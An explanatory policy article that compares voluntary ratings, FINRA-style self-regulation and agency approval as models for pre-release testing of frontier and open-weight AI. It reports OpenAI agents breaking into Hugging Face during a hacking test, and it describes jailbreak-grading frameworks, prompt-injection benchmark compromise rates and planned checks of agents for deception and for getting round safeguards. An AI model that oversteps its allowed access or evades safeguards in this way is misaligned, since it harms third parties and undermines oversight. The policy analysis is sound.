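# Voluntary Ratings or Mandatory Testing Before Release: The MPAA, FINRA and DMV Comparisons for AI Models, and What They Mean for Open-Weight Models

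## The dispute and its basic terms

Pre-release review of an AI model is testing by someone other than its developer before the public gets it. In 2026 American technologists and officials argued over whether such review should be voluntary or legally required for the most capable models, and over who should do the testing. As of July, Congress had yet to pass any meaningful law on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). With no statute to debate, people drew comparisons to the institutions that already evaluate films, stockbrokers, cars, aircraft and medicines.

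One host of *All-In*, a podcast by venture investors about technology and politics, argued that the AI industry should certify its own models, much as the film and video-game industries rate their products. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed firmer oversight in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026. The standards body he wanted would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American securities brokers. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and a government agency oversees it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts *All-In* and was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, warned against "a DMV for AI". A DMV, or department of motor vehicles, is a state office where Americans get driving licences and register cars, and is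 known for long waits.

Sacks used that phrase, by which he meant any regulatory agency for AI, in an August quarrel with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, not with Hassabis (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). TechCentral reports that in June Amodei had called for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models. Whether Sacks's complaint also applies to a private body like the one Hassabis proposes depends on what that body could forbid, which changes between the two stages of Hassabis's plan.

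### Frontier, open and closed

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Every proposal needs a more precise definition, because the definition determines which developers it covers. Hassabis would let the standards body choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), set thresholds on them, and update both as models improve. A developer whose model clears the thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab", and everyone else, including most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. According to Kahn, Amodei pointed to rules that Anthropic had supported, some of which exempt companies with little revenue or a small training budget, while others cover only the most capable models.

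These thresholds cover different developers. A company knows its revenue and training budget before it has a model, but it can get a benchmark score only once it has something to test. However, revenue and spending don't measure danger precisely. A small team can spend very little improving someone else's model and still produce a highly capable system. A benchmark would catch that system even if its developer fell below a spending threshold.

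That kind of borrowing is possible because a trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. Many people call such models open source, though strictly, the term also requires the release of the code and information about the training data. A derivative model is made by training existing weights further, merging them with another model's, or compressing them to fit a smaller machine.

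Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, and monitor use for abuse. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. The other safeguards are part of the service around the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer without them.

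The case of Claude Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows most clearly what this means after release. Within days, according to TechCentral, researchers at Amazon got past one of its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and it found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic thought the problem minor and showed that weaker rival models could do the same. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, nevertheless put Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, under export controls. The order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everybody, after what it says was about 90 minutes' warning. Those details come from Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan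 article, though its outline of the shutdown matches TechCentral's. Anthropic switched both models back on two weeks after the shutdown.

A single company, Anthropic, was able to carry out the order overnight for every user in the world, and then to reverse it. It could also have taken a milder step, such as tightening a filter, closing the accounts of people who abused the flaw, or swapping in a retrained version without its customers having to do anything.

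If Anthropic had instead published the weights of Fable 5 on launch day, it could still have taken down its own download page and released a corrected model. But the copies already on other people's machines would have kept working with the flaw, and the people most interested in the flaw would have had the least reason to update. Anthropic would also have had no record of what those people were asking the model to do. Review before release is one of several chances to catch a problem in a closed model, but it is the last chance for the developer of an open-weight model to be sure of fixing a problem for everybody.

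The term "pre-release review" doesn't specify whether the result is binding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate, calls it "preflight testing". In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he asks that it be mandatory, transparent and independent, perhaps on the model of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He adds that the White House already does some testing of this kind, but without the features he considers critical.

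### From self-certification to approval

The proposals and existing practices fall into five types, listed in the table from loosest to strictest. The institutions in brackets are familiar examples, and the entries describe the formal rules.

| Regime | Who sets the test | Who runs it | Who pays | What happens to a developer that refuses or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (new cars in the US) | The developer; for cars, the government writes the standard | The developer | The developer | No outside examiner holds up the release; lawsuits may follow, and for cars fines and recalls |
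| Voluntary rating (films in the US) | An industry body | The body's raters | The developer, through a fee | It may release without a rating; a harsh grade is no ban, though sellers and customers may stay away |
| Voluntary government testing (CAISI in the US, the AI Security Institute in the UK) | A government unit, often in consultation with the developer | The government unit | Mostly taxpayers | No legal penalty; the developer decides what to do about a bad result |
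| Supervised self-regulation with compulsory membership (FINRA) | An industry-funded body under a government supervisor | The body | The members, through fees | It can lose access to the market |
| Approval by an agency (the FDA for drugs, the FAA for aircraft) | The agency, under a statute | The agency, or the developer under the agency's rules | Taxpayers and applicants | It may not release the product |

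Sacks stands near the top of the table. He argued in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that developers are responsible for the safety of their technology. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wants product liability to discipline them, with no approval regime. How strict that would be in practice depends on the courts. Liability starts with an injury, and the victim has to trace it to a particular model and find a developer who can pay, which is harder when the model is a derivative of another derivative.

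The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 goes a little further than self-certification. It is voluntary and 308 words long, according to the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027. Each company hires its own external auditor. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the arrangement was "no substitute for hard law".

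A rating is the only regime in the table that a product cannot fail. The rater grades the product on a scale, and the public decides what to do with the grade. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a leaderboard from an independent benchmarking company, already does something close to this for AI, comparing open-weight and closed models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), the index tests models on both legitimate and harmful requests, so a model does not look good just for refusing everything. In one respect, such an index has more reach than a film board that waits for submissions, because anyone with the hardware can download and grade an open-weight model, whether or not its developer asked.

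In practice, the United States has had voluntary government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the government has pushed developers to submit theirs a month before release. The testing is legally voluntary, but developers may not experience it that way. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed the wide release of new models in 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration, the Los Angeles Times reported. Hassabis, whose company was also in talks with officials about a release, said that doing this ad hoc "isn't very sustainable in the longer term".

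Hassabis's standards body would fit one row of the table at first and another later. Developers would initially share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, he would require frontier models to pass them before deployment in the American market, whether open or closed and regardless of country of origin.

Amodei's agency and Marcus's preferred model belong in the bottom row. A bill that senior senators of both parties were negotiating in the autumn of 2026 is close to this approach. Reuters, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, reported that the bill would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, and that companies could challenge a block in federal court. An approval regime makes a developer wait for the agency's permission, whereas a blocking power lets it release a model unless the government objects. Under a blocking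 power, a slow or understaffed office would therefore not delay releases, but it would not stop unsafe ones either. Much of the argument about queues depends on which of these systems a law would create.

### Who judges, and whether the judgment binds

The comparisons with film boards, FINRA and the DMV differ in whether industry or the state judges the model and in whether the judgment is binding. From the second row of the table down, the judges are industry, government, industry and government, and an adverse result can keep a developer out of the market only in the last two rows. A person can therefore want industry to make binding judgments, roughly as it does for American brokers, or want government testers whose findings are not binding.

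Some of the comparisons look different when the questions are kept apart. Hassabis invokes FINRA, but brokers who deal with the public generally must join FINRA, whereas in the first stage of his plan a developer could decline to submit a model and release it anyway. That stage is closer to the film board on the question of whether the judgment binds. The FINRA comparison fits only the second stage, when a frontier model would need a pass from a single examiner before it could go on sale. That requirement gives the plan much in common with the approval regime that Sacks attacks.

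Sacks has two separate objections. He predicts long queues, which could form wherever a test is compulsory and the examiner is slow, largely regardless of whether the examiner works for the state or an industry body. He also objects to government power. In November he forecast a federal department of AI whose regulators would hold back models until developers met their concerns about "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. An independent private examiner would answer at least part of this second objection.

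The heads of the large developers accept that Washington should regulate them, "differing mainly on who holds the authority", Axios wrote in a line that TechCentral quotes. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, focuses on enforcement. He argues that international standards bodies in finance worked because countries that ignored them faced real consequences, and that without consequences "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

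Wheeler's point bears on what the companies did next. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the three developers planned to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. With no law behind it either, the body could bind only the companies that agreed to be bound. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, said that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

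"Industry" and "state" are rough labels. TechCentral reports that the board Hassabis describes would have a majority of independent experts, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers. Most of its money would come from the companies under review, and federal agencies would help with tests related to national security. A critic could call that capture by industry or control by Washington, and the design alone does not rule out either.

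Whichever testing regime is chosen, the government can still restrict a model under other laws. Lutnick's order against Fable 5 rested on export-control law, and TechCentral points out that Hassabis's body would leave those powers where they are. A developer could therefore pass a voluntary or compulsory review and still receive such an order. An order against a closed model takes effect as soon as the developer complies, but if the model is open-weight, the government could order American companies to stop hosting or selling it and would still have no practical way to reach everyone who already had a copy.

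## Film-style ratings and what they would mean for AI

### From approval to ratings

Before American films had ratings, the film industry ran its own approval system. In the early 1900s more than 45 cities and states had censorship boards, according to *The Movie Rating System* (2010), a handbook by the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), the office that rates American films. A studio had to cut a film to suit each board or lose that market. In 1922 the big studios formed a trade association, which was known for decades as the MPAA and is now the Motion Picture Association (MPA). Members had to submit every film to the association before distribution, and it passed or failed each one under a list of prohibitions known as the Hays Code.

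This depended on the studios' willingness to obey, which ended in the 1960s. The association refused its seal to Michelangelo Antonioni's *Blow-Up*, which contained nudity, and MGM released it anyway through a subsidiary. Then in April 1968 the Supreme Court held that states and cities could keep children from books and films that adults were free to see, which made a new round of local censorship possible. Jack Valenti, the association's president, spent five months negotiating with cinema owners, independent distributors, film-makers' guilds and religious groups, and ratings replaced the code on 1 November 1968. The last local board, in Dallas, lasted until the 1990s. It disbanded the year after Valenti urged it to honour the ratings, according to the MPAA.

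So the studios accepted ratings partly because they expected something worse from government. The *Blow-Up* episode is also a warning for any pact among AI developers. MGM had agreed to release only approved films, and it kept to that until it wanted to sell an unapproved one.

### How a film gets its rating

A producer applies, pays a fee and sends in the film. CARA's *Submit a Film* lists standard fees ranging from $3,150 for films that cost less than $500,000 to $27,000 for films that cost more than $75 million. Small distributors that had no part in making a film pay less.

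A group of raters then watches the whole film. Under MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), every rater must be a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry, and most of their names stay secret so that nobody can lobby them. In 2018 there were five mothers and four fathers, whose earlier jobs included social work, construction and chiropractic care, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (2018). Each rater writes down a preliminary vote before the group discusses the film. The group then decides the rating by simple majority, according to CARA's *Resources & FAQs*. The producer hears within a day or two of the screening.

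The raters estimate which rating most American parents would give a film. They don't assess its quality or whether it would harm a child. The grades run from G (all ages) through PG and PG-13 to R, where under-17s need an adult with them, and NC-17, where nobody aged 17 or under gets in. A few criteria are almost mechanical. A single use of one of the harsher sexual swear words as an expletive means at least a PG-13, and a second such expletive means an R, unless two-thirds of the raters vote for an exception.

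A producer who dislikes a rating can edit the film and resubmit it without a further fee, and a senior rater will explain which scenes led to the rating. The producer can also appeal to a different board, made up largely of people from studios and cinema companies, where two-thirds of those voting must find the rating "clearly erroneous" to overturn it. Independent producers can also release the film unrated. MPA members have agreed by contract not to do this for films they put in cinemas, so the system is compulsory for the major studios and voluntary for independents.

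Producers rarely appeal a film's rating. Of nearly 30,000 films in the first fifty years, they appealed the ratings of 428, or 1.4%, the Los Angeles Times reported. The board overturned the ratings of about 0.6% of all films, or roughly two in five of those appealed. These figures leave out the cuts that film-makers make beforehand, so few appeals need not mean that producers mostly find the ratings fair. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, an early critique, estimated that the raters had "in some way reshaped" close to half of commercial films. That figure is old and comes from a hostile critic, but CARA itself acknowledges that many film-makers edit to get a milder rating. A voluntary rating can therefore change a product a good deal before the public sees it, which is what advocates of AI ratings would want.

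Two of the MPA's rules matter for the comparison with AI. The rating symbols are registered trademarks, and a producer may not apply them to its own film. A rating also covers only the version the raters saw, so every copy on release must be identical to that version, and a different cut needs its own rating. If the MPA revokes a rating, rated copies must leave cinemas at once, and home distributors receive a written request to return theirs.

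### Enforcement by cinemas and shops

Film raters cannot stop anyone from watching a film. Cinemas enforce the ratings by checking identification and turning children away, and shops do the same with discs. The cinema chain Regal describes enforcement as "purely voluntary" in *MPAA Ratings* and says the overwhelming majority of cinemas take part. Most cinemas also prefer to show rated films, so many independent producers pay for a rating the law does not require.

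Other businesses also penalize films with harsh ratings. Television advertisements for an NC-17 film generally cannot run before 10 p.m., print advertisements are harder to place, and some cinemas are reluctant to show the film, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2011). Occasionally a harsh rating becomes an advantage. When *Sweet Sweetback's Baadasssss Song* got an X in 1971, its director, Melvin Van Peebles, made the dispute part of his marketing campaign, according to Washingtonian's *How Movie Ratings Were Born in DC* (2018).

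### The video-game board

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) is the body most like the film board, and in some ways a better guide to rating software. The games industry set it up in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games. A game may last a hundred hours and go differently for every player, so the raters cannot see all of it. For a game sold on disc, the publisher fills in a questionnaire and sends a video of the most extreme content. The raters work from those, so the publisher selects most of the evidence. The board checks games after release and can fine a company up to $1 million for hiding content. For many games sold only by download, the developer answers an online questionnaire and software assigns the rating.

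In 2005, players of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which had an M rating (17 and over), found that a small modification unlocked a sex scene the developer had disabled but left in the game's files. The ESRB changed the rating to Adults Only, and large retailers took the game off their shelves. The original rating was accurate for the game as the publisher meant people to play it but didn't account for the locked scene on the disc. The ESRB now expects publishers to disclose locked content too.

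An AI developer would struggle to comply with a rule like that, because nobody knows everything a large model can do. The *San Andreas* case is closest to that of an open-weight model, which anyone who downloads the weights can modify, though retailers could at least stop selling the game until the publisher replaced it.

Neither American board answers to the government, but Australia's rating system does. The annual report of Australia's Classification Board describes a law that lets companies classify their own products, in some cases with tools that a minister has approved, while the board oversees their decisions.

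### How well the ratings work

The best evidence on enforcement comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. From 2000 it sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to shops and cinemas to try to buy entertainment rated for older people. In the first survey, 85% of those who tried bought an M-rated game and 46% bought a ticket to an R-rated film. In the survey published in 2013, those figures had fallen to 13% and 24%, and 30% were able to buy an R-rated film on DVD.

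That is a large improvement in a system with no legal penalty for the seller. But the sellers knew that a federal agency was checking on them and publishing the results, and politicians had been threatening legislation for years, so it is hard to say how much they would have improved without that pressure. The surveys also tested only whether sellers respected the label, not whether the label was right.

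The evidence on whether the labels are right is less favourable. *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (Thompson and Yokota, 2004) compared the ratings of films released between 1992 and 2003 with content scores from independent reviewing services for parents. Films in the middle grades had more violence, sex and swearing at the end of the period than films with the same rating had at the start, a trend critics call ratings creep. CARA would reply that a rating is supposed to follow what parents currently think, and parents seem content, since 91% said in CARA's own 2023 survey that ratings helped them choose. That defence is reasonable where the standard is taste, but it would not work for a test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, because the attack would do the same damage even if the public had grown used to such models.

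Independent film-makers have long complained that the board treats the big studios more leniently, and Kirby Dick made a documentary about it, *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006). *The Ratings Game* (Waguespack and Sorenson, 2011) gives the complaint some support. It compared films with similar content and found that those from the association's member studios, and from well-connected directors and producers, tended to get milder ratings. This could happen without favouritism, because a studio that submits films every month learns how to argue and what to cut. The fees also take up a larger share of small producers' budgets. The top fee of $27,000 is less than 0.04% of what the film cost, while the $3,150 fee for a film made for under $500,000 is at least 0.6%.

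Smaller AI companies already fear something similar. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the American giants of using safety as a cover for seeking a monopoly, according to *回应安全担忧 AI巨头推动设立自律监管机构*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He was criticizing the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, but a ratings board paid for by the same companies would invite the same charge.

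### Ratings proposals for AI

The *All-In* host's self-certification plan is the simplest. The large AI companies would agree on a set of tests and apply them to their own models. This is looser than Valenti's film rating system, in which a studio can neither assess its own film nor put the rating symbol on it. A closer precedent is the ESRB's online questionnaire for downloaded games, but even there the board can correct a rating afterwards. The signatories of the White House accord have at least promised an outside auditor.

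A fuller proposal appeared in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. It begins with lawsuits over two teenagers who died by suicide after prolonged use of AI companions, and the state laws that followed. If two states require "factually accurate" companions for children, they may well disagree about the right answer to a question about faith or sexual identity, and a start-up would have to build two products. The article compares this to the local film censors of the 1960s and recommends the remedy the film industry adopted, a voluntary national rating.

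Developers would submit their systems to a third party, which would label them by use, for instance "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". To guard against capture, the article recommends public criteria and a council on which developers of all sizes, state regulators, consumer groups and academics would serve staggered terms. State attorneys general could use their existing powers against deceptive business practices to pursue a company that faked or misrepresented a rating. They would need engineers and data scientists to do this, and the article suggests paying for them with state and federal money. This enforcement of ratings would not reach a company that never sought one, because it would have nothing to misrepresent.

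The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a narrower proposal in November 2026. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework grades jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) that could help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

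| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools and models already offer | Roughly what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending or special access to find | Anyone can look it up |

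The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Their sum gives a grade from low to critical, though capability gain has the most weight and limits how much the other scores can change the grade. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

This rates a flaw, whereas a film board rates the whole product. It would help developers decide how urgently to fix a flaw and give rival companies a common vocabulary, but it could not be used to judge whether a model was fit for release. Capability gain is also measured against freely available tools, so the same jailbreak will score lower as those tools improve, and a 0 in 2028 may describe something more dangerous than a 0 in 2026. That makes sense for deciding which flaw to patch first, because an attacker gains little from a hard route to something easily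 available elsewhere. But it builds ratings creep into the method. The release of a powerful open-weight model could also lower the scores of jailbreaks in closed models even though the overall danger had risen.

### Harm to the viewer and harm to others

A film rating informs the person at risk, or that person's parents, so that they can avoid the harm by skipping the film. AI companions for children fit this pattern well, since the child is the one who may get hurt and a parent can often decide whether the child uses the product. ProMarket's proposal is strongest for these products, and its comparison with film is most exact.

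The dispute over frontier models is mostly about harm to people who didn't choose to use them. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have heard of the model, and a label warning that it is good at hacking gives the hospital no way to protect itself. The label might even help the criminal choose a model, much as an X rating once helped to sell *Sweetback*. To prevent this kind of harm, somebody has to restrict the sale or change the product.

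Cinemas enforce film ratings by restricting ticket sales, and a ratings scheme for AI would need some business to do the same. Cloud companies are the obvious candidates, because most organisations run large models on rented machines, and a cloud company could refuse to offer an unrated model. But Google and Microsoft both sell cloud services and develop models, so they would be enforcing ratings against their competitors and themselves. Cloud companies might also struggle to tell what a customer was running on a rented machine. App stores already ask developers which ages their apps are suitable for, and could easily require a rating for a companion chatbot, but they can't control models that people use through a website or download to their own computers.

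Insurers could charge more to cover a company that uses unrated models, or refuse to cover it. They have a financial reason to care whether a rating is accurate, which cinemas never had. But insurers worry about losses their own policyholders would have to pay for, and their terms would not affect criminals, who do not buy policies.

Business buyers may be the most promising audience for ratings, and independent raters already serve them. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades AI systems against a reference system. No system reached the top grade of "Excellent" in its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, but MLCommons withheld the vendors' names, so buyers could not use the results to choose. The start-up Gray Swan publishes names in a tracker with 17 benchmarks, which it launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports very large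 differences. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open-weight model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says that a business hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in".

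A business would pay attention to that result because a hijacked model could leak the business's data. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, but a buyer has much less at stake in that finding. A bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions has little commercial reason to reject the cheapest one because somebody else might use it to make a poison. Even if the bank did reject it, the person who wanted the poison could still buy the model.

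Cinemas can also apply their rule more easily than any AI gatekeeper could, because it depends only on age, and an usher can usually see roughly how old someone is. A security engineer and a thief may type the same request about software flaws, and whether it is dangerous depends on what they mean to do with the answer.

### Customers and liability

Opponents of mandatory testing reply that developers already have good reasons to be careful. In a post of 13 September 2026 that Townhall (2026) reproduces, Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that they were free to slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that slowing down would also be in their interest, because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and because customers punish models that behave unpredictably. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,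 wrote two days later that people will not want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so laboratories have a strong motive to make models do what people intend. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Zuckerberg considers market incentives and legal liability the best protection against AI's risks, and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, thinks market forces are enough to make companies innovate safely.

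This argument has considerable merit. A company that sells to banks and hospitals loses business when its models go wrong, and it knows its products better than an examiner who has them for a month. Liability doesn't require a regulator to guess in advance which harms will matter. It also protects people other than customers, since American product-liability law generally lets injured bystanders sue.

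Sacks's own example supports the argument but also shows its limits. He wrote that after "the Hugging Face episode" it was simply good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The embarrassment does seem to have made developers more cautious, but only after a third party had been harmed.

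The argument from customer demand is weakest when a customer wants to do harm. Zuckerberg argues that people want models that follow their instructions, but criminals want this too. A developer that refuses dangerous requests may lose those customers to a competitor that accepts them, and it will also annoy some honest customers, so competition can push developers towards weaker safeguards.

Liability is meant to cover this gap by making the developer pay for harm to others. But the threat of liability stops growing once the damage exceeds what the developer could pay. A company worth $1 billion has no more to lose from causing $100 billion of damage than from causing $1 billion. A defendant can also argue that the criminal, not the developer, caused the harm, and American courts have not settled when that argument should succeed in AI cases. The ProMarket article's proposal would weaken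 the threat further by offering developers a lower risk of liability as a reward for getting their products rated. If the tests behind the rating were poor, victims could be worse off than with no rating.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for Sacks's position. Someone who downloads the weights may pay nothing and never deal with the developer again, so the developer has no subscription to lose. The licence usually disclaims responsibility for what users do. The disclaimer may not bind an injured third party, but even a victim who can trace an attack to a particular model may find that its developer is in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

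## FINRA and the standards body proposed for frontier AI

### How FINRA supervises brokers

Federal law requires nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, whereas an independent film-maker can release a film without a rating. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to close its brokerage business. Membership in FINRA's predecessor was voluntary until Congress made it compulsory in 1983. FINRA now has more than 3,000 member firms with over 600,000 registered brokers.

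FINRA's members pay for their own supervision, and no tax money goes into its budget. A firm's annual fees depend mainly on its revenue and on how many brokers it registers, and FINRA also collects a small charge on many trades. Mark Thomas points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that the board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

FINRA writes rules for its members, such as how a firm must supervise its staff and what a broker must know about a customer before recommending an investment. It files each proposed rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and needs the SEC's approval for most of them. The SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments and decides whether it is consistent with federal securities law, which can take up to 240 days after publication in a difficult case. The SEC can also add to or delete a FINRA rule without a request from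 FINRA.

Brokers have to pass qualifying examinations before they can sell securities. FINRA's inspectors visit firms periodically, and more often if they consider a firm risky, to check trading records, emails, customer complaints and whether the firm holds enough capital. If they find a breach, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend or bar individual brokers, or expel the firm. In 2021 it imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood for failings that included giving customers misleading information and system failures during the market turmoil of March 2020. It also ordered Robinhood to pay customers about $12.6 million.

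Most firms that FINRA charges settle. A firm that fights the charge gets a hearing before a panel that usually includes two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA, a private body, therefore makes most of the decisions, but the SEC, a government agency, can overturn the most important ones.

### Supervising firms and approving products

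FINRA does not generally test or approve financial products before sale. When a company first offers shares to the public, the SEC reviews the company's disclosures, and neither body decides whether the shares are worth buying. FINRA usually gets involved later, when it checks whether a broker had a reasonable basis for recommending them to a particular customer.

FINRA does review some things in advance. The banks that manage a public offering must usually file their terms with FINRA, and they cannot take part until it says it has no objection. But FINRA checks whether the banks' pay and terms are fair, so a bad investment with reasonable fees can still go on sale. In its first year, a new member must file its public advertisements at least ten business days before using them. Established firms file some kinds, including many advertisements for mutual funds, within ten business days after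 first use. FINRA also vets every new firm before it can open for business, which can take around six months.

An AI regulator modeled closely on FINRA would therefore focus mainly on developers. It would decide which companies were fit to build frontier models, inspect their security and internal testing, and fine them for breaking rules, but it would seldom delay a particular model. Hassabis wants a body with FINRA's industry funding and government oversight, but its main job would be to examine products before sale, which is much closer to what the FDA does with drugs. FINRA's history is good evidence on whether a private body can govern the competing companies that fund it, but it offers very little evidence on whether anyone could test a frontier model properly in a month.

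### The Hassabis plan

In his July essay, Hassabis suggests that the United States set up either a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. Besides setting the benchmarks, the body would encourage frontier developers to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems against intruders, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. These recommendations are the part of the plan most like FINRA's everyday work, but Hassabis presents them as best practices, with no penalty for ignoring them.

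The body's main work would be reviewing models for up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological threat. They would also check agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for attempts to get around safeguards and signs of deception. Hassabis also wants the body to encourage watermarking AI-generated images and having models write out their reasoning in a form people can read. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

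Developers would help design the first tests, because they have most of the expertise. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write "held-out" tests that developers have never seen. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. He would also update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace those that become too easy.

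FINRA's rulemaking process would be too slow for quarterly updates. If each new set of tests had to go through a process like the SEC's, which can take 240 days, the body could be two sets behind by the time it got a decision. Congress could avoid this delay by having the supervisor approve the general method and letting staff change individual tests, though the choice of tests may well determine whether a model passes.

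The essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The idea of an independent majority comes from Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which is based partly on an interview with Hassabis. Axios adds that he would like some of the experts to have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He also told Axios that being a "frontier" developer would carry prestige. That prestige might attract some companies during the voluntary stage, but a company in a hurry to release a model may value the month more.

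Hassabis says that passing the tests could quickly become compulsory once they had proved "effective and robust". He doesn't say who would decide whether they had met that standard, or what the pass mark would be. Setting a pass mark would be hard because any frontier model is highly capable by definition, and the ability to find software flaws helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. The body would need to decide how much dangerous ability it could accept in a model with strong safeguards. The answer would presumably be different for a model whose users can remove the safeguards.

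He also gives the body two jobs after release. It would work with developers to fix critical vulnerabilities, and it could coordinate a slowdown among them if the situation became serious enough, a power with no equivalent at FINRA.

### Rival designs

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, before Hassabis did. In June, Google published a version it called a "FARO", and in July Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop another. The table compares these designs with FINRA and the body that three of the companies later planned for themselves.

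| Design | Funding | Board | Supervisor | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Fees from member firms | 12 public and 10 industry governors | The SEC | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Hassabis | Mostly industry | Independent experts and open-source representatives, with industry and government seats according to Axios | The federal government; no agency named | None at first; later, no US release without a pass |
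| Thomas | A charge on companies that provide computing power | An independent majority of two or three; members elect the industry governors | A new agency in the Commerce Department, built from CAISI | Extra testing or monitoring by the body; suspensions and large fines by the supervisor |
| Google's FARO | Industry, following FINRA | Little detail, by Thomas's account | The federal government | Models must meet a standard before release; penalties left open |
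| The Bessent plan | Probably industry, following FINRA | Not reported | The SEC | Not reported |
| The companies' own body | Not reported | Leadership under discussion | None | Not reported |

Thomas gives by far the most detail, and he differs from Hassabis on who should decide which models count as frontier. Hassabis leaves this to the standards body, while Thomas would give it to the government supervisor because existing members could otherwise set the definition to suit themselves and burden a rival. He would begin with any organisation that has a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Only a handful of models on the market have reached that threshold. He accepts that it measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do, and would later replace it with a capability test.

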